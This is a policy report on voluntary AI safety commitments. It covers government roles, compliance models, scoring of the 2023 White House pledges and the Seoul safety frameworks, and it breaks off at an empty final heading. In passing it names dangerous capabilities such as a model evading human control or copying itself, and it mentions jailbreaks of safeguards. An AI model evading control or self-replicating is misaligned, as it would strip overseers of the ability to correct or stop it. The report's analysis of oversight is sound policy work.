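# What governments can do about voluntary AI safety commitments

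## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what a public body can do about them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that a company makes, without being legally required to, about how it will develop or release artificial intelligence. Most of the promises that concern governments come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition includes models not yet known to have such capabilities because developers often discover a capability only after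 training, and sometimes only after release.

Companies' promises vary less than the number of documents suggests. They promise to test a model before release, including for how useful it would be to someone planning an attack. They promise to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promise to report the model's capabilities, limits and test results. Many now publish a safety framework as well, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds one.

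Governments negotiate some of these promises with companies. The best-known example is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a single list that officials agreed with the companies. Companies write other promises themselves, and choose the content, the wording and when to revise them. Who writes a promise affects what it contains. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted environmental programmes by how far public authorities took part in them. They found that industries writing their own programmes typically set qualitative aims and made no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. Their examples came from chemicals, electricity and mining, but a company in any industry has little reason to write a penalty into its own promise. The two kinds can also mix in AI, as when companies at a 2024 summit in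 Seoul promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and each then wrote its own.

### Four roles short of law

A public body (a ministry, agency, regulator or intergovernmental organisation) can act on such promises in four ways without passing a law.

Monitoring means finding out whether a company does what it promised, by reading its disclosures, asking it questions, testing its models or auditing it. This can take fairly little work. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a secretariat that would follow up with companies between international summits. When a new system came out, the secretariat would check whether the developer had notified the authorities and shared its risk assessment with outside assessors.

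Encouragement is anything short of compulsion that gets companies to make promises and keep them. For example, a government purchasing office might prefer suppliers with a published safety framework, or a minister might signal that a bill is ready if companies do not act.

Harmonisation means making promises similar enough that outsiders can compare them and a company can meet several at once. An example would be a single reporting form that many governments accept.

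Public narrative is what officials tell the public about AI risk and company conduct, and how that affects what people then demand. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the British government's statement that the 2024 pledges "ensure" leading companies will provide transparency and accountability. Someone who hears that may reasonably conclude that the problem is being dealt with.

Unlike all of this, legislation binds companies whether or not they agree, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get an authority's permission before it releases a model, or even trains one. Anderljung and colleagues also make this distinction, calling self-regulation an important first step and treating enforcement powers and licences as things a government would have to add.

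The boundary does leak. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes in consumer markets, describes financial-services schemes that a business had to join in order to get an operating licence, which leaves rather little of the word "voluntary". Informal pressure can shade into compulsion as well. The Global Network Initiative, in *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*, warns that a government can use the threat of regulation, or of withholding benefits, to push companies into changing their models to suit its own objectives. At the other extreme, governments often do very little. They had a formal part in developing fewer than half of the OECD's 23 schemes, and a far smaller part in enforcing them. (The OECD chose its cases to illustrate how self-regulation can help, and left out areas where it had failed, so the study is a guide to what governments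 do and a poor guide to whether it works.)

### When a company keeps its promise

If any of these roles changes what a company does, it presumably does so by changing what the company stands to gain or lose. A toy inequality makes the routes visible. Suppose that a company keeps a promise when

C ≤ B + pL + qR

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, and B is the company's benefit from keeping it, such as fewer accidents or more trust from customers. The chance that somebody notices a breach is p, and L is what the company loses if they do. If pledges fail, the chance of a binding law rises by q, and R is what that law would cost the company.

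If C = 10, B = 3, p = 0.1, L = 20, q = 0.05 and R = 40, the right side is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is less than 10, so the company breaks its promise. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If an agency starts reading disclosures and testing models, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, the right side becomes 3 + 10 + 2 = 15 and the company complies. A p of 0.25 would have been just enough. Watching companies costs money, though. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that somebody has to enforce even a voluntary policy, and that theorists had largely ignored the expense.

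Harmonisation works on the other side of the inequality, by lowering C. If one report replaces several and C falls from 10 to 6, the original 7 is enough without closer monitoring. Weakening the promise can lower C by the same amount, but it is a worse way to do so. The OECD lists this among the hazards of self-regulation, because drafters may water down a scheme to win the industry's support. The inequality holds in both cases, so a high rate of compliance is not by itself a good sign.

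Encouragement can raise B or q. A purchasing preference worth 3 to the company would raise B to 6, which is just enough to change its decision, as would a credible bill that raised q to 0.125. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some reason to think that B is too low without help. It models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may spend too little on safety because the downstream firms capture part of the value and do not fully pay for it.

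Public narrative mainly affects L. A breach hurts a company most when customers and legislators thought the promise mattered and learn that the company broke it. Officials who praise a pledge without checking it may lower L, since people who believe the matter is settled have less reason to react. If L drops from 20 to 8, the company under close monitoring no longer keeps its promise, because it faces 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 against a cost of 10. The company whose costs harmonisation had cut to 6 also breaks its promise, because its right side is now 5.8. Praise could also raise L by making a promise famous and a breach embarrassing. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone checks that companies keep their promises.

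*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a similar problem. Developers in a simulated market choose whether to pay extra for safety, and users choose whether to adopt the product, some of them after consulting a media outlet. A careful outlet charges users, investigates and usually identifies a developer correctly, while a careless one is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. The model's payoffs imply that if all users follow an outlet with accuracy a, safety is worthwhile for a developer only when (2a − 1) times the benefit of adoption exceeds the extra cost of being safe. At an accuracy of 0.9, safe conduct earns the developer an extra 80 per cent of that benefit. At 0.5 it earns nothing extra, however much users care about safety. In the simulations, cooperation between developers and users collapsed when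 the information was too unreliable, or when safety or good information cost too much. The paper is about journalists, not governments, but official praise that goes to careful and careless companies alike is just as uninformative as a careless outlet.

### The threat of a law, and who answers to it

Theorists have studied the regulatory threat, qR, for longer than the other terms, mostly in environmental economics. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain while a legislature might pass a law. They show that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. How much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the socially best level, but it may not.

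A made-up example helps show why a bargain is always available. Suppose a cut of x units costs the firm x², so that each further unit costs more than the last, and there is an even chance of a law requiring a cut of 10. The firm's expected cost is then 50, and a regulator who waits can expect an average cut of 5. A certain cut of 5 would cost the firm only 25, and it would accept a cut of up to about 7, so both sides would do better with any deal between 5 and 7 than by waiting. With an 80 per cent chance of a law, the range rises to between 8 and almost 9. With a 10 per cent chance, it falls to between 1 and about 3, so a weak threat can produce a genuine agreement that achieves little.

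Most early models in this line assumed that the firm would then keep its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption. In Glachant's model, the regulator's only recourse against a firm that cheats is to go to the legislature later. The firm therefore complies only if the agreement costs it no more than the future law would, discounted for delay and including the cost of lobbying to soften that law. A firm that cares little about the future may sign only to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. This seems a realistic possibility in AI, where a lead of some months can be worth a great deal.

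The bigger problem is that a law applies to a whole industry, while each company controls only its own conduct. Suppose ten companies have made the promise in the worked example. If all ten breaking it would raise the chance of a law by 0.5, and each breach contributes equally, that would give a q of 0.05. Every company would rather see all ten comply than all ten cheat, since universal compliance spares it an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20 for a net cost of 7. But its own compliance lowers the chance of a law by only 0.05, an expected saving of 0.05 × 40 = 2, so it does better to cheat while the other nine comply. Such a company is a free rider, which benefits from the industry's good reputation without bearing the cost of earning it. Segerson and Miceli find that the prospect of free riding can make firms and regulators less likely to reach an agreement.

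Dawson and Segerson (2003) are more optimistic in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. In their simplest example, two identical firms emit 10 units each, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If the firms miss the target, both will pay a tax of $4 a unit. If both take part, each cuts its emissions to 8, but if only one does, it has to cut to 6 while the other still emits 10. The table gives the profits, with firm 1's first.

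| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

A firm prefers to stay out if its rival takes part, because it ends up with 100 rather than 96. If its rival stays out, the firm prefers to do all the work itself, because that leaves it with 84 rather than the 64 it would have after tax. So one firm does all the work, and the industry still meets the target. Dawson and Segerson get a similar outcome with many firms, where some do the work and the rest free-ride.

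This comfort probably does not extend to AI. Total pollution is the sum of what each firm emits, so one firm's extra cuts can offset another's neglect. But if an AI developer releases a dangerous model untested, more careful testing by its rivals does not contain that model. Partial participation may therefore do little to protect the public from many of the risks that worry governments.

A strong enough threat can, however, lead an industry to discipline itself. Börkey and Lévêque compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a code of good environmental practice, in Canada and France. Canadian companies adopted it in the 1980s after a series of major chemical accidents, when they feared new legislation and local opposition. They later brought in outsiders to check each plant. French companies adopted it in 1990 under no such pressure and relied on self-reporting. The programme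 was stricter in Canada, where companies had more to fear, but two countries are a small sample.

### A race in which someone punishes cheats

People other than lawmakers can also punish a broken promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studied promises between competitors in an AI race. It used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have done well.

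In one model, two developers work towards a large prize over many rounds. Safe work is slower and costs more. Unsafe work is s times as fast (s > 1) but carries a probability d of a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's gains. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − d, so, ignoring small running costs, both do better by being safe when s(1 − d) < 1. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and because of this incentive, safe work prevails only if 3s(1 − d) < 1. If s = 1.5 and the disaster risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent, both developers would be better off safe, yet the population of developers drifts towards unsafe work.

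Han and colleagues then let the developers make a mutual pledge before they start, which takes effect only if both agree. If a developer pledges and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that declines to pledge may take risks without punishment, but committed developers will not work safely alongside it. These pledges made unsafe work rarer in the troublesome band. They also did not suppress fast development where the risk was low, whereas punishing every risk-taker, pledged or not, did. Some developers that broke their pledge survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much.

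In the model, voluntary commitments do well at every level of risk, provided that somebody sanctions those who break them. In terms of the toy inequality, Han and colleagues assume that p is 1 and that L is big enough to hurt, which is most of what a public body would like to bring about. Their measure of the collective good is also narrow, because it includes the two developers' gains and losses but not the harm a disaster might do to anyone else. With s = 1.5, unsafe work is the best collective outcome in the model when the risk of disaster is, say, 30 per cent, and governments should not take that result as advice.

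Rival firms might also sanction each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that continuously choose their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed pace. It finds that the threat of mutual racing later can give both firms a reason to hold back now. This presumably works only if each firm can see how fast the other is going, so it still depends on monitoring.

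### The case for and against

The usual case for voluntary measures begins with speed and flexibility. Companies and officials can agree on a promise well before a legislature could pass a statute, and can change it if it turns out to be a bad one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of meeting the same aim without organising everything around legal risk, and can follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

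Perhaps the best argument for voluntary commitments is that legislators can learn from them. Good rules are hard to write for a technology that nobody understands well, and bad rules are difficult to remove. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that a practice which has worked voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a law requiring it would be workable. Wildeford also notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A safety practice that most of the industry has adopted can therefore count against a company that skipped it, which may give a promise some legal force without a new statute.

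Critics reply first that a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. Wang and colleagues write that, without a penalty, a company can decline to take part, claim to take part but change nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or carry it out in a way that outsiders cannot verify. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that only reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties enforce pure self-regulation, and argues that some safety attestations mean little unless a trusted outsider certifies them.

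Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. One of the 2023 pledges, for example, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. Announcing such a pledge can itself do harm because, as Wang and colleagues observe, it may create the illusion that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford, who describes the case, accepts that the change may have been justified and that this flexibility is part of the appeal of voluntary measures. The problem is that Google made the decision alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that frontier developers' voluntary commitments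 have the weakest institutional design, even though they are the arrangement actually in use for the most capable systems.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Wildeford thinks pledges are a good place to start and expects that governments will soon need stronger measures. Anderljung and colleagues, who want regulation, also start from self-regulation. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, reads the economic literature as showing that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if they are carefully designed, and probably not otherwise. The two camps disagree mostly about how long to wait. The argument from learning depends on having time to learn, and Wildeford doubts that AI will allow the decades that aviation had. The argument also depends on someone recording what companies did about their promises. If no public body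 does this, legislators who take up the subject some years later will know little more than they did at the start.

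## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that seven companies had signed eight voluntary commitments on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) presented its signature alongside other AI policies. The White House invited the companies, praised them and discussed future laws, but it did not assign anyone to check what they did afterwards.

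### What the companies signed

The table lists the commitments in order. The last column gives the signatories' average score in the study by Wang and colleagues, which this section describes in full.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous uses, such as weapons design, hacking and self-replication | 35% |
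| 2. Information sharing | Work toward telling governments and other companies about risks, and join a forum on safety standards | 53% |
| 3. Weight security | Limit access to unreleased model weights and watch for insider threats | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Provenance | Watermark AI-made sound and images, or otherwise record their origin | 92% |
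| 6. Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | 64% |
| 7. Societal risks | Advance safety and privacy research, protect children, empower trust and safety teams | 55% |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate students, workers and citizens | 35% |

Much of the wording lets each company decide how much is enough. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information, to pay "significant attention" to the listed dangers and to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment". They would publish tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as was "responsible". Some of this discretion is sensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But nobody specified how much testing or publishing would satisfy the promise.

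The promises also leave unclear which models they cover. In July the companies limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover most of the large models that came later. If it means the day of release, they cover only a model that takes the lead, not a close second. For the September signatories, the promises cover models more powerful than the same company's best existing one. That test suits companies like Adobe or Salesforce, which were never likely to lead the field, but it excludes any model even slightly weaker than the company's own best.

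### What the White House offered and implied

The companies appeared with the president and received much praise. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the text of the July commitments, presents them as an important first step.

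Officials also said that rules would follow. In that day's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios in *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that Biden would ask Congress for more power to monitor and regulate the industry. By September, the White House was calling the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the text that the White House published that month, the companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

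This was probably a weaker regulatory threat than it sounds. Such a threat gives companies a reason to keep a promise only if breaking it makes a law more likely, but the White House said it was working on an order and a bill in any case. A company might still sign in the hope of shaping the rules, and there is some sign that this would have worked. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reports that the executive order of October 2023 expanded on the commitments.

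Zients promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that there was still no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

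### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

No official body scored the companies on their commitments, so Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford did. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 decisions. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers did not count leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

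Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and then all four discussed the rest. Points and zeros were about equally common, so two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. That makes the result less impressive than the researchers' description of it as "substantial" agreement suggests. They trace much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If two careful readers disagree about a quarter of the items, a company could easily argue that it kept its word.

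The average score ranges from 52 to 54 per cent across different versions of the paper. This report uses the results in the published version, which give an average of 53.3 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7, Microsoft with 73.3, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7 each. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

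Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks in areas such as weapons or child safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

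Companies scored worst on weight security, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. The same paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, and the difference is entirely due to how Palantir is scored. In the longer version, Wang and colleagues give Palantir the full three points on this commitment by default because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models. The higher average includes those points, while the lower one counts Palantir among the 11 zeros.

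Defaults like this raise scores more than one might expect. Eight companies got full marks for provenance because their flagship models make no sound or images. Palantir's 14 points in the longer version include seven for things it does not make. Leaving out the default points, and the items they belong to, lowers the overall average to just under 50 per cent.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's result supports that explanation, since it signed in July but scored 36.7 per cent, well below the September average. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum,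 an industry association for developers of advanced models, and they averaged 74.4 per cent against 40.7 for everyone else. Membership was worth up to two points for information sharing, but that accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The gap between July and September signatories probably reflects the kind of company that the White House invited first, rather than the date of signing.

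### One promise, from text to score

The fourth commitment shows how much the results depend on the scoring method. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders who find flaws. Wang and colleagues split this promise into two indicators, one for creating a new scheme and one for extending an old one.

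Google extended its existing software bounty programme to cover attacks on generative AI, which earned it the second point. It missed the first because it had not started a separate scheme, so it scored 50 per cent. But the promise joins the two actions with "or", so Google kept it as written. Adobe, Amazon and Meta lost a point in the same way, and Inflection lost one because it had no older programme to extend. If either action is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, and the average score rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

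Other reviewers would have been stricter about the same bounty programmes. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman considers the promise so loose that such a bounty arguably complied with it. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, partly because they read a 2023 OpenAI page as extending the bounty to model issues. The programme may have changed between the two reviews, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers read the same rules differently. A public body could have settled the question by asking OpenAI.

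### What the scores cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Google, for instance, scored zero for keeping its weights in a secure environment because it had published nothing on the subject for its Gemini models, though it almost certainly protects those weights.

Companies can have good reasons for withholding information. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, and the company may not have the right to publish information it has shared with a government. The companies also had not promised to document their compliance. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything.

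Wang and colleagues concede all of this but still defend their method. They argue that companies that make a prominent public promise should expect the public to judge them by what they disclose, and one of the commitments' three declared aims was to earn public trust. They also observe that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme without explaining how the programme catches people. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without weakening their security.

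This is a good reply to the complaint about secrecy, but the score still measures disclosure rather than conduct. The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

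The method also takes companies' documents at face value. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming based on its red-teaming network and its report on the o1 model. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. The study's rules excluded this account because it came from a newspaper.

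### Did signing change anything?

The law firm Slaughter and May was skeptical from the start. Its *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* observes that the companies would be testing their models before release anyway, and that several already published some information about them while withholding the rest. The commitments did not make clear how much more the companies now had to do.

Wang and colleagues' evidence cannot settle this, because they did not score what the companies were doing before they signed. Their automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Some of the credited work is even older. Meta's points for climate research and education rest on pages from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children on a source from 2019. These companies may well be keeping their promises,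 but the promises did not cause this earlier work.

Reviews from around the first anniversary found similarly mixed results. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Transformer found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

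Miller collected the companies' accounts in November 2024. All seven said they were testing their systems both internally and externally, and six gave details. None of their updates contained the word "audit". Miller also quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who said that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report on testing and performance with each major new system. That is more or less right for the original seven, five of which published evaluations of severe risks by Wang and colleagues' standard. None of the other nine signatories did.

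The Frontier Model Forum is perhaps the best candidate for a real effect of the commitments. Companies promised to establish or join a forum on safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this one in the same month. Miller describes it as one of the first steps they took. But the promise may have described a plan they already had. Testing whether the commitments changed what companies did would require scoring the signatories as they stood in June 2023 and comparing them with similar companies that never signed. On present evidence, it seems likely that the commitments mostly described what the leading developers were already doing or about to do, and that they had little effect on the later signatories.

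Wang and colleagues suggest an easier remedy for future pledges: after six months, each company would publish a report on what it did about each promise and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. They also want promises to specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and to fit the company's business. The White House partly adopted the last idea in September 2024, when it obtained commitments against AI-made sexual images. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft took on different duties, depending on the platforms they run.

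### After the change of administration

The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments "were not undone". No office had been monitoring them, so there was little to undo. The companies had said they would keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues, and Congress had passed none. But the commitments don't specify which jurisdiction's regulations count, so a company might now argue that a state or European rule has already released it from its promises.

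Companies' incentives to keep the commitments had changed more than the text of the commitments. The officials who had promised to use every available means had left, and the order they had presented as the next step was no longer in force. Companies may well have taken the commitments less seriously after that, but Wang and colleagues' evidence ends three weeks before the change, so it cannot show whether they did. The White House turned to a new accord in 2026.

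### An accord without a government

In February 2024, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. No government was a party to it. The signatories agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI tools to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The organisers coordinate and support the signatories, according to the conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

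The accord's 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, made eight pledges. They promised to build tools to mark AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, detect and respond to deceptive material, share what they learned, publish their policies, consult civil society and educate voters. Like the White House commitments, the accord had no common measure of success and no auditor.

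The Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, reviewed the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The signatories had had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published progress updates in September, and the Brennan Center made its own request in December. The emails it published show that it asked for specific efforts under each numbered commitment.

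On average, the companies' reports addressed 66.4 per cent of the eight pledges. Many answers gave little detail. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without naming a mechanism. Google, by contrast, described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The Brennan Center for Justice rated each answer as showing that a company had met a pledge, partly met it, or failed to report any progress. It excused companies from pledges that did not fit their business, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm. It accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so its ratings, like Wang and colleagues' scores, favour companies that describe their work well.

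The response rates are more informative than the ratings. About 85 per cent of the signatories gave Warner some information, while fewer than half reported to the accord's website and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Warner had no power under the accord and, as far as the review shows, only wrote a letter. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Warner wrote six months before the US election and the Brennan Center wrote after it. But the website's updates also came out before the election, and most companies ignored the invitation to contribute. Companies seem to have been more willing to answer a senator than an advocacy group or each other.

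## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and company safety frameworks

Unlike the White House commitments, the commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul gave companies a deadline and an outline to follow. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies would each publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nobody was responsible under the text for judging what the companies wrote.

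Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, all based outside the United States except xAI. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later, bringing the total to 20.

### What a framework had to contain

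AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the text of the commitments. The first four of its eight numbered paragraphs matter most. In them, a company agrees to assess its models' risks, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also agrees to explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. Companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

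Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen. The company would test its model for that ability. If the model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and securing its weights, and check that they worked. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to stop. This promise is much more demanding than the White House list, in which companies agreed to look for dangers but did not say what they would do if they found any.

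The other four paragraphs deal with resources and openness. Companies promise to keep improving their methods and to assign staff to the work. They also promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. The words "if at all" apparently allow a company to comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

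The preamble also repeats the eight White House commitments, nearly item by item, in one long sentence. This was an easy way to extend the same American list to companies in France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Parts of the Seoul text improve on the White House one. Companies have to explain how they chose their risk thresholds, and a note at the end says it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached one. But each company still sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared ones. The companies wrote their frameworks without these shared thresholds.

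The text also gives companies a way out. Because the science is changing, their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", provided that they publish updates and explain why. That seemed a small concession in 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who published, and when

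METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) as the three signatories that had released detailed policies before they signed. The other 13 companies had about nine months to write theirs. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all 16 companies just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists six companies as having met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. The ITU, a United Nations agency, took these figures from the Midas Project's tracker, presumably because no government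 had published any.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, for a total of eight, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

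On that stricter count, six of the original 16 companies still had no proper framework, the same number the Midas Project had found falling short in February. Nobody was responsible for following up with companies that missed the deadline, and if these are the same six, none of them caught up in the rest of the year.

Even so, the evidence that these commitments changed something is better than it is for the White House list. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven later published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. This timing suggests the deadline mattered, though some companies might have written a framework anyway, since European and Californian rules that refer to such documents were on the way. At least this part of the promise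 was easy to check, because a signatory either has a framework or doesn't.

### Similar headings, different contents

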